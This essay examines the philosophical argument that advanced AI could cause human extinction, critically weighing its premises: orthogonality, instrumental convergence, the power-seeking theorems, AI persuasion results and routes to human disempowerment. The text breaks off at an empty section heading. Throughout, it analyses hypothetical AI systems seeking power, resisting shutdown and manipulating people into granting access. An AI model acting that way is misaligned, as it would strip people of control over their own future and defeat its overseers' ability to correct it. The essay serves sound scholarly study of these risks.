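# Arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction: their weak points, and the case for building resilience

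## The argument for extinction, premise by premise

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction concerns machines that nobody has built yet. In outline, companies build systems far more capable than any person, those systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and people lose control over events and then die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies.

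Politicians have since taken up the argument. In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected signatures from scientists and public figures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who recount this history in a review of the academic literature, think such warnings distract regulators from the harms AI already causes.

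People on both sides use the key terms loosely. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Extinction* means the death of every human being, so even a plague that killed nine people in ten would fall far short of it, leaving some 800 million alive. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) follows another philosopher, Toby Ord, in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Disempowerment could meet that definition, so a person can believe that AI poses an existential risk without believing that it poses a risk of extinction.

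*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Even a customer-service program that closes complaints instead of resolving them is misaligned.

*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, call the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains that believers treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only a weaker claim, that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent again, and at some point they will pass the human level.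 Carlsmith's argument assumes even less, requiring only systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Objections to the idea of an AI that excels at everything or knows everything therefore don't apply to his version.

### The five premises

The argument then goes as follows.

1. People will build AI far more capable than humans, and its capability will give it power over the world.
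2. It will have goals that conflict with ours.
3. This will happen too fast, or too irreversibly, for anyone to correct.
4. Humans will lose control.
5. Loss of control will end in extinction.

Proponents usually draw two further inferences: that the probability of extinction is substantial, and that this probability justifies drastic policy.

Premise 1 combines a forecast with a causal claim, and one could accept either without the other. Carlsmith supports the possibility of such machines with a comparison borrowed from Bostrom. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, compared with two billion cycles for a modern processor, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. Human ability is therefore unlikely to be the upper limit. The causal claim rests on humanity's own record. No other species reshapes its surroundings on anything like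 our scale, and something about human minds seems to explain the difference.

Premise 2 rests on two ideas that Bostrom's book popularized. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Even a harmless-looking goal might therefore bring a machine into conflict with people who need the same resources or want to switch it off. The two ideas support different claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists misalignment and power-seeking separately, since a system might pursue the wrong goal without seeking power.

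Premise 3 sets AI apart from other dangerous technologies, where people have mostly learned from accidents. Carlsmith compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup, whereas a capable system with goals of its own might work against the people trying to contain it. The premise requires only one of "too fast" and "too irreversibly". The fast version usually involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. In the irreversible version, humans lose power and cannot regain it, which could take decades and does not require an intelligence explosion.

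Premise 4 amounts to disempowerment, by which Carlsmith means machines taking power from people who no longer control them. He does not assume that humans should keep power in all circumstances. Premise 5 is the step from humans losing power to humans dying out. Supporting it requires a reason why the systems in charge would kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect, and a means of reaching the last survivors.

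Each premise assumes the ones before it, so firmly rejecting any one of them blocks this route to the conclusion. But the premises are all worded with "will", which makes them stronger than what many worried people believe. Carlsmith, for example, attaches only a rough probability to each of his own premises. Showing that a premise is uncertain therefore lowers the probability of extinction without refuting the claim that there is a risk. The first inference determines how far that probability falls. Its result is what people in the field call *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

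A current proposal by US senator Bernie Sanders is an example of the second inference. In September 2026 he said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor reject such measures. They see AI as the same general kind of technology as electricity or the internet, and they argue that if this is right, drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

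### Where this form comes from

Bostrom's book supplied much of the material, including the picture of a single system that pulls rapidly ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the worry into an explicit argument with a deadline of 2070 and put less weight on speed and on a single dominant system. His premises, each conditional on those above it, are these:

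- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, that make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world, and that represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over humans would bring about.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
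- Some deployed systems do meet such inputs and seek power with serious effects, for which his yardstick is more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
- Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The premise about difficulty allows that safe systems are possible. Carlsmith claims only that flawed ones are much easier to build and that their flaws may not show, which is enough to cause trouble if developers are in a hurry.

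Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives a shorter, three-part outline of the case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk). The first part is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are useful, because training may produce them without anyone intending it, and because a system with some goals may come to pursue them more consistently. The second is that the outcomes it pursues will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, because good goals are hard to specify and any chosen goal is hard to instil. The third is that a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gathering power over a long period.

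Grace's first two parts spell out premise 2 in more detail than Carlsmith does, while her third combines premises 1, 3 and 4. Carlsmith's list ends with disempowerment and classes that as the catastrophe. One of Grace's two routes leads to the destruction of humanity, and the other only to a future that humans do not control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and assert premise 5 in full strength in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The book became a bestseller, and the journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes Yudkowsky as the godfather of the "doomer" camp. So the version that the public knows best has a stronger conclusion than the versions with the most explicit premises, and support for Carlsmith's conclusion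 does not automatically carry over to it.

### How such an argument can fail

An argument contains an *invalid step* when its conclusion could be false even if everything before it were true. One example is "nobody can align AI perfectly, so advanced AI will be a catastrophe". Grace points out that humans differ in their values too, and that some divergence is presumably tolerable, so imperfect alignment does not by itself imply catastrophe.

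*Equivocation* is the use of one word in two senses, so that a conclusion seems to follow when it does not. Grace's example is "goal-directed". Companies have good commercial reasons to want AI that is goal-directed in the weak sense that it reliably works towards some result, such as a tidy house or a profitable shop. The danger comes from AI that is goal-directed in a much stronger sense, taking every effective opportunity to advance its goal and so having a use for all the resources there are. Evidence that the market will produce weakly goal-directed AI does not yet show that it will produce the dangerous kind.

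The most common failure is a *premise that lacks support*. For example, someone might argue that AI will help to improve AI, that this feedback will be extremely fast, and that people will therefore have no time to react. The conclusion follows, but the claim that the feedback will be extremely fast needs its own evidence. Technology already helps to improve technology, as Grace notes, and feedback loops can run at very different speeds.

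Most of the fallacies that critics allege turn out to be of this last kind, because repairing the others tends to turn them into it. The alignment example becomes valid if we add the premise that any departure from human values is catastrophic, but then the dispute is over whether that premise is true. If "goal-directed" keeps its strong sense throughout, the equivocation disappears, but the commercial argument no longer shows that anyone will build such a system. After these repairs, the critic's objection is a request for evidence, which is harder to dismiss than a charge of bad logic and also easier for the other side to meet.

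Recorded arguments about AI partly support this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but seldom about present facts. The method assumes that speakers mean to be coherent and supplies the premises that would make them so, so it tends to find a missing premise where a harsher reader would find a mistake. The study also covers only one podcast and does not test whether any premise is true.

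That study pairs the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who expects the dangers to stay manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about premise 3, specifically how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, so evidence would have to address those two questions. LeCun's side also has unsupported premises. Part of his confidence rests on the forecast that everybody will have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them.

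Bareis and colleagues are more critical. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims, often with little support, and a habit of describing AI in human terms. However, their sample excludes books and blog posts, including those by Bostrom and Grace, so their findings apply more to the journal literature than to the strongest versions of the argument.

Grace calls the missing pieces "gaps" and allows that someone may be able to fill them. Her most general test is to rerun the outline with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that diverge from human ones, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities, yet few people expect them to end the world. One can reply that corporations are made of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough. Any of these replies may be right, but the difference should then be a stated premise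 of the argument about AI. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

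Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both men were talking about future systems. Each said that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

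Much of the argument that followed was about motives. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of warning about their products to advertise how powerful they are. Coxon is a poor example of this, because he left Anthropic with no shares, which is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had none because he had been there for four months and shares vest after six.

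It has no bearing on whether he was right. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, complain that the public debate allowed only two views, either that the danger is real and imminent or that the warnings are hype or an attempt to capture regulators. They think the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety. This is a problem for lazy critics as much as for believers, since exposing a motive would not refute a premise either.

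According to an essay in Prospect, the coverage hardly examined the assumption that people who make a technology must understand its dangers best. Developers' experience is some evidence on premise 2, because they see first-hand how far training controls what a model does. It is weaker evidence on whether whole societies would lose control, or whether everyone would then die. In his most widely repeated sentence, Coxon stated the conclusion without any premises. Elsewhere in the thread he committed to premise 1, predicting superhuman systems that could soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".

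## Does more intelligence mean more power?

Coxon's prediction goes from skill to power within one sentence. Premise 1 does the same, but the step can be easy to miss there because people use the word "intelligence" to mean at least three different things.

*Task skill* is being good at one thing, as a chess program is good at chess. *General problem-solving* is coping with unfamiliar tasks, as a competent person does when starting a new job. *Power* is "the ability to modify one's environment", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. People often have one of these without the others. A hereditary monarch can have a great deal of power and no particular talent, while many talented academics have little power.

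Most of the evidence about AI concerns task skill, because that is what tests measure. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam mostly rewards memory for the law, whereas preparing a legal filing takes judgment and has no single correct answer. Even a test on the right task can mislead. A tool built by the company Epic to predict sepsis looked accurate in the company's own trials but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the trials it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. A high score is therefore some evidence of general problem-solving but little evidence of power, and premise 1 needs an argument for each step, from task skill to general problem-solving and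 from there to power.

### The charge of equivocation

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises. One is the "singularity claim" that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that a superintelligence is possible and might have a goal at odds with human existence, as Cannon explained in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post inviting readers of the forum LessWrong to find mistakes in the paper.

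On their account, the premises are plausible only if each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. A machine built to produce as many tyres as possible might have only *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. It would speed up the production line and negotiate the price of rubber. Instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but a machine that considers only the tyre business does not seem to threaten humanity. To become a threat, it would have to consider the wider world and notice, for example, that governments control the rubber supply and can fall. That takes *general intelligence*. But a machine with general intelligence can presumably also ask whether the world needs so many tyres, and it is then no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

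The conclusion does not follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false if they use the same sense. They still think instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though superintelligence would not be the reason.

An obvious reply is that both premises can use the same notion of capability, which is the ability to find and carry out actions that achieve a result, across a wide range of results and circumstances. A system with enough of this ability would consider actions outside the factory, because some of the best ways to get more tyres lie there. It could do so without asking whether making more tyres is worthwhile, because considering unusual means is just thorough means-end reasoning.

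Even a machine that did reflect on its goal might keep it. A fraudster can understand a lecture on ethics and still keep the money. When people do change their goals on reflection, it is usually because a goal conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine that cared only about tyres would have no such conflict. This would be different if there were moral truths that any good enough reasoner would both discover and be moved by. Some philosophers believe there are, but the charge of equivocation would then depend on a controversial theory of ethics, which it was meant to avoid.

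The reply largely succeeds. The charge does not apply to Carlsmith's version of the argument in any case, because a system could have every ability on his list without ever questioning its goals. However, a definition can show only that a system could use a wide range of means while keeping its goals fixed. It cannot show that real training will produce such a system, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence that it will.

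### Intelligence as a quantity

Pinker doubts that the machine in premise 1 makes sense. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and made his case in writing instead. In a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed about the world. He returned to the subject at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to do so.

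Some people do talk about intelligence in the way Pinker objects to. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That claim needs a scale with a zero and equal units, like the one for weight, and nobody has one for intelligence. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes a similar complaint about a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. According to the essay, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed.

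But Alexander only needs to rank models, not measure them on such a scale. Ranking is easy when one model is better at everything, and he claims GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything. He compares the objection to *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is not a single quantity. A word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. There may be no good answer to whether a snake dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall is bigger than a person, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

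Alexander admits that today's AI and today's humans are closely matched, with models beating people at many things and losing to them at others. He predicts that as models improve, they will eventually surpass people even in the models' weakest areas. This is more likely if abilities rise together. Psychologists have found something like a general factor of intelligence in rats, and others have found one across species of primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering.

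The correlation between AI models' scores on different tests is decent evidence against the idea that a model is a collection of unrelated skills, but it is weaker evidence that machines will surpass humans at everything. Newer models have generally had more computing power and data than older ones, so almost any two skills would improve together, much as height and vocabulary increase together in children. The correlation also covers only skills that people have tested, and it would not reveal an ability at which no model was improving.

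Still, predicting that the trend will continue has so far been more accurate than predicting that it will stop. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but according to Alexander, later models avoided many of them. Alexander accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but he sees no reason why it should do so just short of the human level. The observation that intelligence is a mechanism doesn't provide a reason, since the human brain is a mechanism too.

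Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer. No amount of thought will reveal all the side effects of a new drug. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with two systems that learned by similar methods. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved in a loop, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. But this took more than two decades, because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organizations, from drug testing to economic policy, because societies will limit the number of such experiments.

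However, humans also have to learn from observation and experiment, so this limit does not by itself favour them. A machine might get more out of the same observations or design better experiments. In some fields the limit hardly matters. Alexander credits an internal OpenAI model with recently solving Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, and a proof doesn't require a laboratory. In hacking, a program can easily attempt a break-in thousands of times against a copy of its target. We should therefore expect mach superiority to be very uneven, with a large lead in mathematics and hacking and perhaps a small one in medicine or in running a country. That rules out an omniscient machine, but not the more modest one that Carlsmith's argument requires.

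### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to go on increasing indefinitely. They deny that power has to follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from human history. Our biology differs little from that of our remote ancestors, yet we can alter the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and technology. They say we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had neither. This weakens the comparison with other species that proponents use to support premise 1. A human mind may be necessary for changing the world on our scale, but it isn't enough, since people had one for most of our history without changing the world that much.

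The same history also gives proponents some support. If one group can become far more powerful than another through better knowledge and tools alone, a machine that produced both faster than people do could gain power in the same way. But it would need much besides intelligence. Human technology took a great many people a very long time to develop, and it required mines, workshops and governments as well as ideas.

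Perhaps one could measure what machines earn instead of their intelligence, since earnings are closer to power than any exam result. OpenAI's charter takes roughly this approach, defining artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that the value of a thing changes with demand even when the thing itself does not. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automating a task tends to lower its price, so people move to work that machines cannot yet do, and what counts as economically valuable work changes. On this view, a machine could take over every job that exists today without making human labour superfluous. Earnings are also an unreliable guide to control, since a very profitable system might have no say in how its profits are used.

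In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how things could go wrong, growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping capable machines from becoming powerful, and so concentrate on making powerful machines benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep machines from gaining that power. Engineers already know how to limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor what it does, stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and make its actions reversible.

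People may not bother to keep AI under human control. In Robbins's scorecard, Pinker takes comfort in the machines' dependence on chips and electricity that humans provide, while Alexander expects humans to hand over the power anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies will be constantly tempted to remove the human bottlenecks and let AI do whole jobs, but they expect companies to hold back because poorly controlled AI will make too many costly errors to make business sense. This is plausible for a clumsy system, but less so for one that has worked well for years, because each year without an accident makes the supervisors look more like a waste of money.

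Their essay also excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics and needs a deeper analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about power. Armies exist to turn technical capability into power over other people. A commander who fears that the enemy's machines react faster also has a reason to loosen control over his own.

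Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for optimism. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since those people can do whatever the AI can do. They acknowledge that chess is an exception, because the human in a human-machine team can hardly do better than play the moves the machine suggests. But they believe such tasks are rare outside games. Few real tasks depend on superhuman speed, and where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. How rare the exceptions are is an empirical question, and Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

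### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both abilities would be very useful to a machine trying to take over. They argue that in both, much of the error comes from chance and human performance is already close to the best possible. They are unsure how much allowance to make for well-known minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting and running out of patience when persuading.

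Most of the evidence on persuasion since then has weakened their case. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Strictly speaking, the canvassing result doesn't contradict the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which participants had nothing to lose in some tests and only a little in others, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so success in these tests is weak evidence that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. The same applies to the canvassing result, because persuading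 someone to donate is very different from persuading a guard to open a laboratory.

The reasoning behind the prediction holds up less well. Professional canvassers cannot have been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, because a machine did nearly three times as well as they did at their own work. The ratio doesn't show how many people the machine persuaded, though, and three times a small number may still be a small number.

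The condition about self-interest is also less reassuring than it looks, because victims of fraud seldom mean to act against their own interests. Most think they have found a bargain. Likewise, an AI system trying to get access to a company's accounts could tell the manager that the access would save money, which might even be true. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would be much easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded, but the canvassing result makes that harder to assume.

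The evidence on forecasting is more mixed. An AI system has won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments in which people compete to predict current events. The win shows that AI can outperform good human forecasters, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim covers geopolitical questions and compares AI with trained people, preferably in teams. One season is also a small sample, and luck may have played a part. They would find it much harder to explain repeated wins by a wide margin over organized teams on geopolitical questions.

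If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance puts a low ceiling on forecasting, that ceiling would apply to machines too, which counts against stories in which a superintelligence works out every move in advance. But people do not always need to see far ahead to win. A general who cannot predict the course of a battle may still win it by reacting faster than his opponent, and Narayanan and Kapoor readily admit that speed is a human limitation.

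## Would advanced AI have hostile goals?

A fast and persuasive machine is dangerous only if it uses those abilities in ways that people don't want. Premise 2 is that it would, because its goals would conflict with ours. Calling such goals "hostile" is slightly misleading, since the machine could harm people without hating them while pursuing something else, as a builder harms frogs by draining a marsh.

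The case for premise 2 starts with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could accompany more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, such as an agent that wants above all to stay stupid, which would not remain superintelligent. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

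The orthogonality thesis implies that advanced AI with hostile goals can exist, but not that it probably will. Similarly, a programmer could easily make a strong chess program play to lose, but it doesn't follow that most chess programs on sale do so. We need a further argument to predict what goals real machines will have.

The usual argument that advanced AI would have hostile goals is instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things make an agent more likely to achieve almost any goal in most circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the standard example, because a switched-off machine cannot make paperclips or cure malaria. Other candidates are resources, information, self-improvement and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

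Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this statement combines the claim that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that agents will actually pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. It is also unclear how much something must help before agents will pursue it. A lottery ticket slightly improves almost anyone's chance of getting what they want, but most people sensibly ignore it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

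Even agents that pursue power may not want much of it. Most people want a salary, for example, but hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. The argument for extinction needs what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks such a strong claim needs an equally strong argument, and the most ambitious attempt to provide one is mathematical.

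### The power-seeking theorems

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the agent pick its favorite of three. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we give each of the four outcomes a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so the door with three outcomes is the better choice three times in four. If the single outcome is shutdown, the agent usually does better by staying on, even if it has no fear of death, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from.

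Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove much more general results of this kind. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states together with rules for how actions move an agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determining how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

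POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

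The main theorems do not require independent draws. They concern all the ways a reward function's values can be rearranged among the states. Suppose one action leaves the agent with options that include a copy of another action's options, with some states relabelled. Each rearrangement that favours the action with fewer options can then be paired with one that favours the action with more, by swapping the labels. Subject to some conditions on which states the agent can reach, the action with more options is therefore optimal in at least as many rearrangements as the other. In the example with the doors, there are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards, and 18 of them put the highest behind the door with three outcomes.

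Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state with no exit. Most reshufflings therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, such an agent usually does better by not dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues, who give this example, conjecture but do not prove that sufficiently far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. They admit that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents.

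The objection that no real machine behaves optimally is not very strong, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. The more serious difficulties concern what is counted in the theorems.

### Objections to the theorems

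Thorstad's simplest objection is that the theorems support the wrong claim. If a machine trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, that affects whether we could stop it, but not whether it would want to disempower us. Power in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. He is right that seeking power in this sense falls well short of catastrophe. The shutdown result still matters, because a machine that resists correction is in conflict with the people trying to correct it, whatever else it wants.

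A cleverer objection involves what he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents would enter, which would give us an easy way to make them safe. But if any sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. This dilemma seems hard to escape for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from the number of states alone.

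Thorstad also asks why reshuffled goals should be evidence about actual ones. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he did not come close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reshufflings that favour crime, but it does not make him more dangerous. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, but that we do know designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that this may be hard.

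In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and still finds less than Bostrom claimed. He finds that rational agents with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but disempowering humans might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

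Some of the disagreement with Gallow is about whether to compare complete plans or the ways plans begin. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to suit an agent with random desires. But if far more plans begin with gaining technology, most of the best plans might begin that way too. One online critic insisted that most agents with random goals would gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what they would do in that situation.

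Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If a position improves on the other in every direction, as a large gift of money or computing power roughly might, practically every agent that has any preferences will choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

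Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, so it may not be clear which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of a half rather than a third. Tarsney proves that if we know almost nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices.

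His exception is the important part for anyone worried about extinction. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be in a position at least nearly as good, by its own standards, as any alternative. If future systems have a good chance of reaching such a position, the problem of ranking lesser kinds of power hardly matters, but we can infer much less from convergence if they will face many strong rivals, as people do. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 1, because a machine has more reason to seek power the more it could plausibly get.

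Tarsney defends only what he calls a "grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He does not claim that real machines will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping that another proposed, everyone has absolute power over the order. His limited claim seems about right, but it leaves open the larger question of which goals training produces.

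### Goals that come from training

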